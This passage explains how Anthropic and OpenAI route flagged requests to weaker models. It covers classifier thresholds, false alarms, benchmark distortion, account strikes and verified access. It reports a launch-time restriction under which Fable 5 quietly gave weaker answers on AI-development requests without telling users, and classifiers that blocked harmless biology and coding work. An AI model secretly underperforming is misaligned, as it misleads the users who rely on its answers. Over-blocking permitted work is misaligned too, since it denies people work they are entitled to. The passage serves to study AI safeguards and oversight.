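
*Missed failures found later* come from complaints, audits and accident reports. A random sample of 10,000 passed actions would contain only 0.2 harmful ones on average, so reviewers should sample more heavily from those with high warning scores and correct for this in their estimates. They should also count each failure in the month the action took place. Otherwise, recent months will seem safer than they were, because nobody has yet discovered all their failures.

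*Results by type of task* or by individual judge can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the average. In Angelova and colleagues' data, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But dividing the data leaves few harmful actions in each group. If the running example had ten equally risky types of task, each would produce only about ten harmful actions a year, so the organisation might need several years of data to tell which types the rule handles badly.

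## Language models that pass flagged requests to a weaker model

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a switching rule with its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5. The model answers most requests itself, but when a classifier flags a request as potentially dangerous, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic has revised the rule several times and published some of the results, so readers can trace how one threshold changed during deployment.

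### How the rule works

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. The classifiers are AI systems separate from Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, describes what happens in its apps:

1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. A flag can therefore come from text that the user didn't write.
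2. If no classifier objects, Fable 5 answers. A classifier can still stop the answer partway through.
3. If a classifier objects, a model from Anthropic's Opus series answers the same request. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label shows which model answered.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user selects Fable 5 again.

This is a latched system with an odd release condition, because the person the rule guards against can return control to the stronger model at any time. That does little damage to safety, because the classifiers also check every later request, and the original request can trigger them again if it is still in the conversation.

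Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have set up a fallback.

The same model can be trusted for one kind of harm and untrusted for another, because a fallback model is trusted for being less able to help with the harm, and that ability varies by subject. Since August, Opus 5 has answered flagged biology and chemistry requests in place of Opus 4.8, which still answers flagged cybersecurity requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 on biology and lets it answer. Opus 5 can't take over the cybersecurity requests as well, because Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that it may itself pass requests for penetration testing or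 exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) to Opus 4.8.

The main danger here is that users will misuse the model. Anthropic found in its own assessment that the model behind Fable 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8, so switching between them would do little to prevent misconduct by the model. Anthropic also gives the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to selected organisations with some of the safeguards removed, which would make no sense if the model were the main threat.

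Users can act strategically, as in an inspection game, and Anthropic has introduced a small penalty by charging for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. The aim is to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on the safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic says its false-alarm rates are lowest. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Limiting the charge in this way fits the theory of inspection games, in which false alarms weaken deterrence.

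Some misuse still gets past the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues describe a self-assessment method that reviews conversations after the reply. Since June, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

### How the boundary moved

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the threshold as a "safety margin". The classifiers block harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find a security flaw, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a margin of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin means a lower threshold, and Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

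Anthropic chose the wide margin partly because of the danger of misuse and partly to avoid delaying the release. It estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have taken weeks or months. The crude rule let people in other fields use the model straight away, but it disadvantaged biologists and security workers.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
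| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Biology classifier revised | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 released | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 released | Safeguards kept, verified access recently expanded |

#### The July tightening

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the new models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often.

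In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Handing those requests to Opus 4.8 prevents almost no harm, because it would give the attacker the same help. In the cost formula, h is close to zero and every override is a loss. The stricter rule can be justified only as a safety margin. If a classifier can't reliably separate these requests from ones where Fable 5 would give much more help than Opus 4.8, blocking both kinds may be the only way to stop the second kind.

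#### The August revision

In August Anthropic raised the threshold and also improved the warning signal. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted content from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm.

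According to Anthropic's announcement, the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, so the company could move the boundary and allow more harmless requests. For example, if the old classifier gave the same score to a question about a blood test and a question about making a virus more infectious, no threshold could allow the first and block the second. If retraining gave the blood test question a much lower score, a threshold between the two scores could do both.

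The 85% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the signal, because raising the old classifier's threshold would also have cut fallbacks. To separate the two effects, an outsider would need to know what share of harmful requests each version caught.

Changing the fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, a stronger model, reduced the loss in answer quality from each remaining false alarm. On one set of general tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 with fallbacks scored 60. But Opus 5 is also better at biology than Opus 4.8, so there is less margin for error in assuming that the fallback is too weak to help an attacker.

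#### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the 60% reduction for cybersecurity in September to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities. The decision changed the definition of harm, so a request that was correctly overridden in July became permitted in September without any change in the request or the classifier's accuracy. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

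Fable 5.2 still passes flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model and that Fable carries the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes. The figure of under 5% of sessions dates from the June rule, which has since been tightened once and relaxed twice, so it is no longer a good guide to how often users meet the fallback.

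### What a rate per session hides

Even in June, that figure was a poor guide to how often any particular user would trigger a fallback. Suppose 4% of all sessions belong to biologists and always trigger a fallback, while the other 96% trigger one only 0.5% of the time. The overall rate is only about 4.5%, but the biologists lose Fable 5 in every session. The real distribution was probably uneven in this way, because at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the fallback.

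The August revision helped students with basic biology questions much more than it helped drug designers. It was aimed at everyday health questions, education and clinical work, and Anthropic later described the 85% as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic's help page advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

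Longer sessions are also more likely to include a false alarm. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of ten requests has a 1% chance of at least one, and a session of 500 has a 39% chance. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a false alarm also takes away more capability on a long task. Because the conversation stays with Opus after a switch, a flag on the fifth of 50 requests also moves the remaining 45 to the weaker model, unless the user notices and switches back.

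A more informative figure would be the share of Fable 5's advantage that remains under the rule for each type of work. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, come closest to measuring this.

### How fallbacks distorted benchmarks

Independent testers who ran Fable 5 at launch were often also testing Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answered flagged requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. It counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score, which ranked first.

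Vals AI, another testing firm, published its results both ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8's answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 percentage points. If the two figures differ only in how Vals AI treated refusals, Opus 4.8 must have answered about 38% of the science questions correctly, so the classifiers flagged at least that share. This doesn't show up in the overall index for the same reason that it doesn't show up in a rate per session.

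Both columns are correct, but for different customers. The first shows roughly what someone gets in Anthropic's app, which switches models automatically, and the second shows what a developer gets without setting up a fallback. Neither measures what Fable 5 could do if it answered every request, and nobody outside Anthropic could measure that with the classifiers on.

Leaving out the flagged tasks doesn't solve the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. The 5.2-point gap doesn't show how much the fallback lowered the pass rate, because the two groups contain different tasks and nobody saw how Fable 5 would have done on the second group, which is the selective labels problem again. The testers' choice to include or leave out flagged tasks could also change the ranking. With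 fallbacks included, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.0%, behind 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests because of a different safeguard. Anthropic's requirement to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

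Anthropic can run the same model with different safeguards, which gives the cleanest measurement of how much the rule reduces performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports 60.9% for the unrestricted model, Mythos 5.1, and 55.8% for the restricted one, Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 completing the tasks on which Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so Mythos leads it by 8.6 points and Fable by 3.5. The safeguards therefore appear to remove about 60% of the lead, though some of the difference could be chance variation between runs. The loss is still striking because the tasks look like ordinary programming and this version of Fable has the relaxed cybersecurity rule.

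Scoring conventions can make the loss look larger. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for any task on which a safeguard intervened. A reader comparing two published scores has to check how such tasks were scored in each case.

### Switches that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but the restriction made its answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

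By the earlier definitions, this was a modification rather than an override because no other model took over, but it was meant to make the answer less useful.

Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction through its safeguards avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Secrecy can help against any strategic opponent, because a visible refusal reveals exactly which requests the rule covers, while a quietly weakened answer reveals much less and may waste the opponent's time.

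Critics objected quickly, including people who usually support Anthropic on safety. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade AI research without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote that the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science". According to Goldman, the critics shared a basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells them it won't.

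That complaint is stronger than one would think from the figure of 0.03%. A visible switch affects only the people whose requests it catches, and they can rephrase, use another model or report a mistake. If the switch is invisible, people working near the restricted subject can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's limits or to deliberate weakening, so they have reason to doubt all the answers. A researcher might abandon a sound idea because Fable 5 gave bad advice about it. Secrecy also deprives the company of complaints, one of the few sources of information about needless overrides.

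By the day after the launch, Anthropic had decided to make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. Such requests now get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, and users see a notice either way.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. The reversal did not resolve this objection, because a narrow version of the restriction remains in force and telling users about it does not reduce the imbalance.

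### OpenAI's rerouting and verified access

OpenAI had begun rerouting some requests four months before Fable 5 appeared. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a programming model released in February, the first the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule this out. The company's safeguards include sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* identifies as GPT-5.2.

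The rule uses a staged check. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides how dangerous that content is. OpenAI set the fast classifier's threshold so that it catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the slower model on a deliberately difficult collection of examples:

| What the slower model judged | Share of dangerous cases caught | Share of flags that were right |
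|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline cases and far fewer dangerous ones, but they do show that OpenAI preferred false alarms to misses. About three in four flags on answers were wrong, and the company says it accepts such mistakes to catch more dangerous activity. Misses were also substantial. In a separate exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the slower model should have blocked, and experts confirmed 132 failures.

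The main difference between OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's is that OpenAI also keeps a running record of each account. Its analysis found that serious attacks are campaigns of many steps, so an account's record can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Flags add up to strikes, experts review the worrying cases, and OpenAI can warn the user, limit the account's access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or close the account. False alarms also accumulate, and a professional who tests security systems all day will collect many.

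OpenAI's remedy is to verify who the user is. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come in the same words from its owner or from someone planning an attack. Even a better classifier can't tell the two apart from the text alone, but knowing who sent the request changes the probability that it is harmful. Suppose the weaker model should handle a certain kind of request whenever the chance of harm is above one in 10,000. If one such request in 1,000 is harmful when it comes from the general public, and one in 100,000 when it comes from vetted security firms, the system should send the public's requests to the weaker model and let the more capable model answer the firms' requests.

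By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Intended use | A typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General work | Declines to write an exploit for a published vulnerability |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most defensive security work | Writes the exploit for testing, but won't run it on a live system |
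| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Runs it on a live system |

OpenAI trained the most permissive version mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than the others. Verification therefore changes the switching rule but leaves the capability about the same, as with Fable and Mythos.

Verification moves some of the risk from the classifier to the vetting process. OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious user might pass the checks, and a thief who takes over a verified account gets its permissions. OpenAI therefore requires members with the most permissive access to use stronger account security, and it continues to monitor them. Even verified defenders can't get help with stealing passwords or deploying malware. For its later GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI requires customers to list in advance the network addresses they will send requests from, and it may suspend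 access if suspicious activity exceeds set limits.

Verified access also doesn't help people who can't get it. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and a student or independent researcher elsewhere got the same false alarms as everyone else. For them, how useful the capable model is still depends on how well the classifier can assess a request without information about who sent it.
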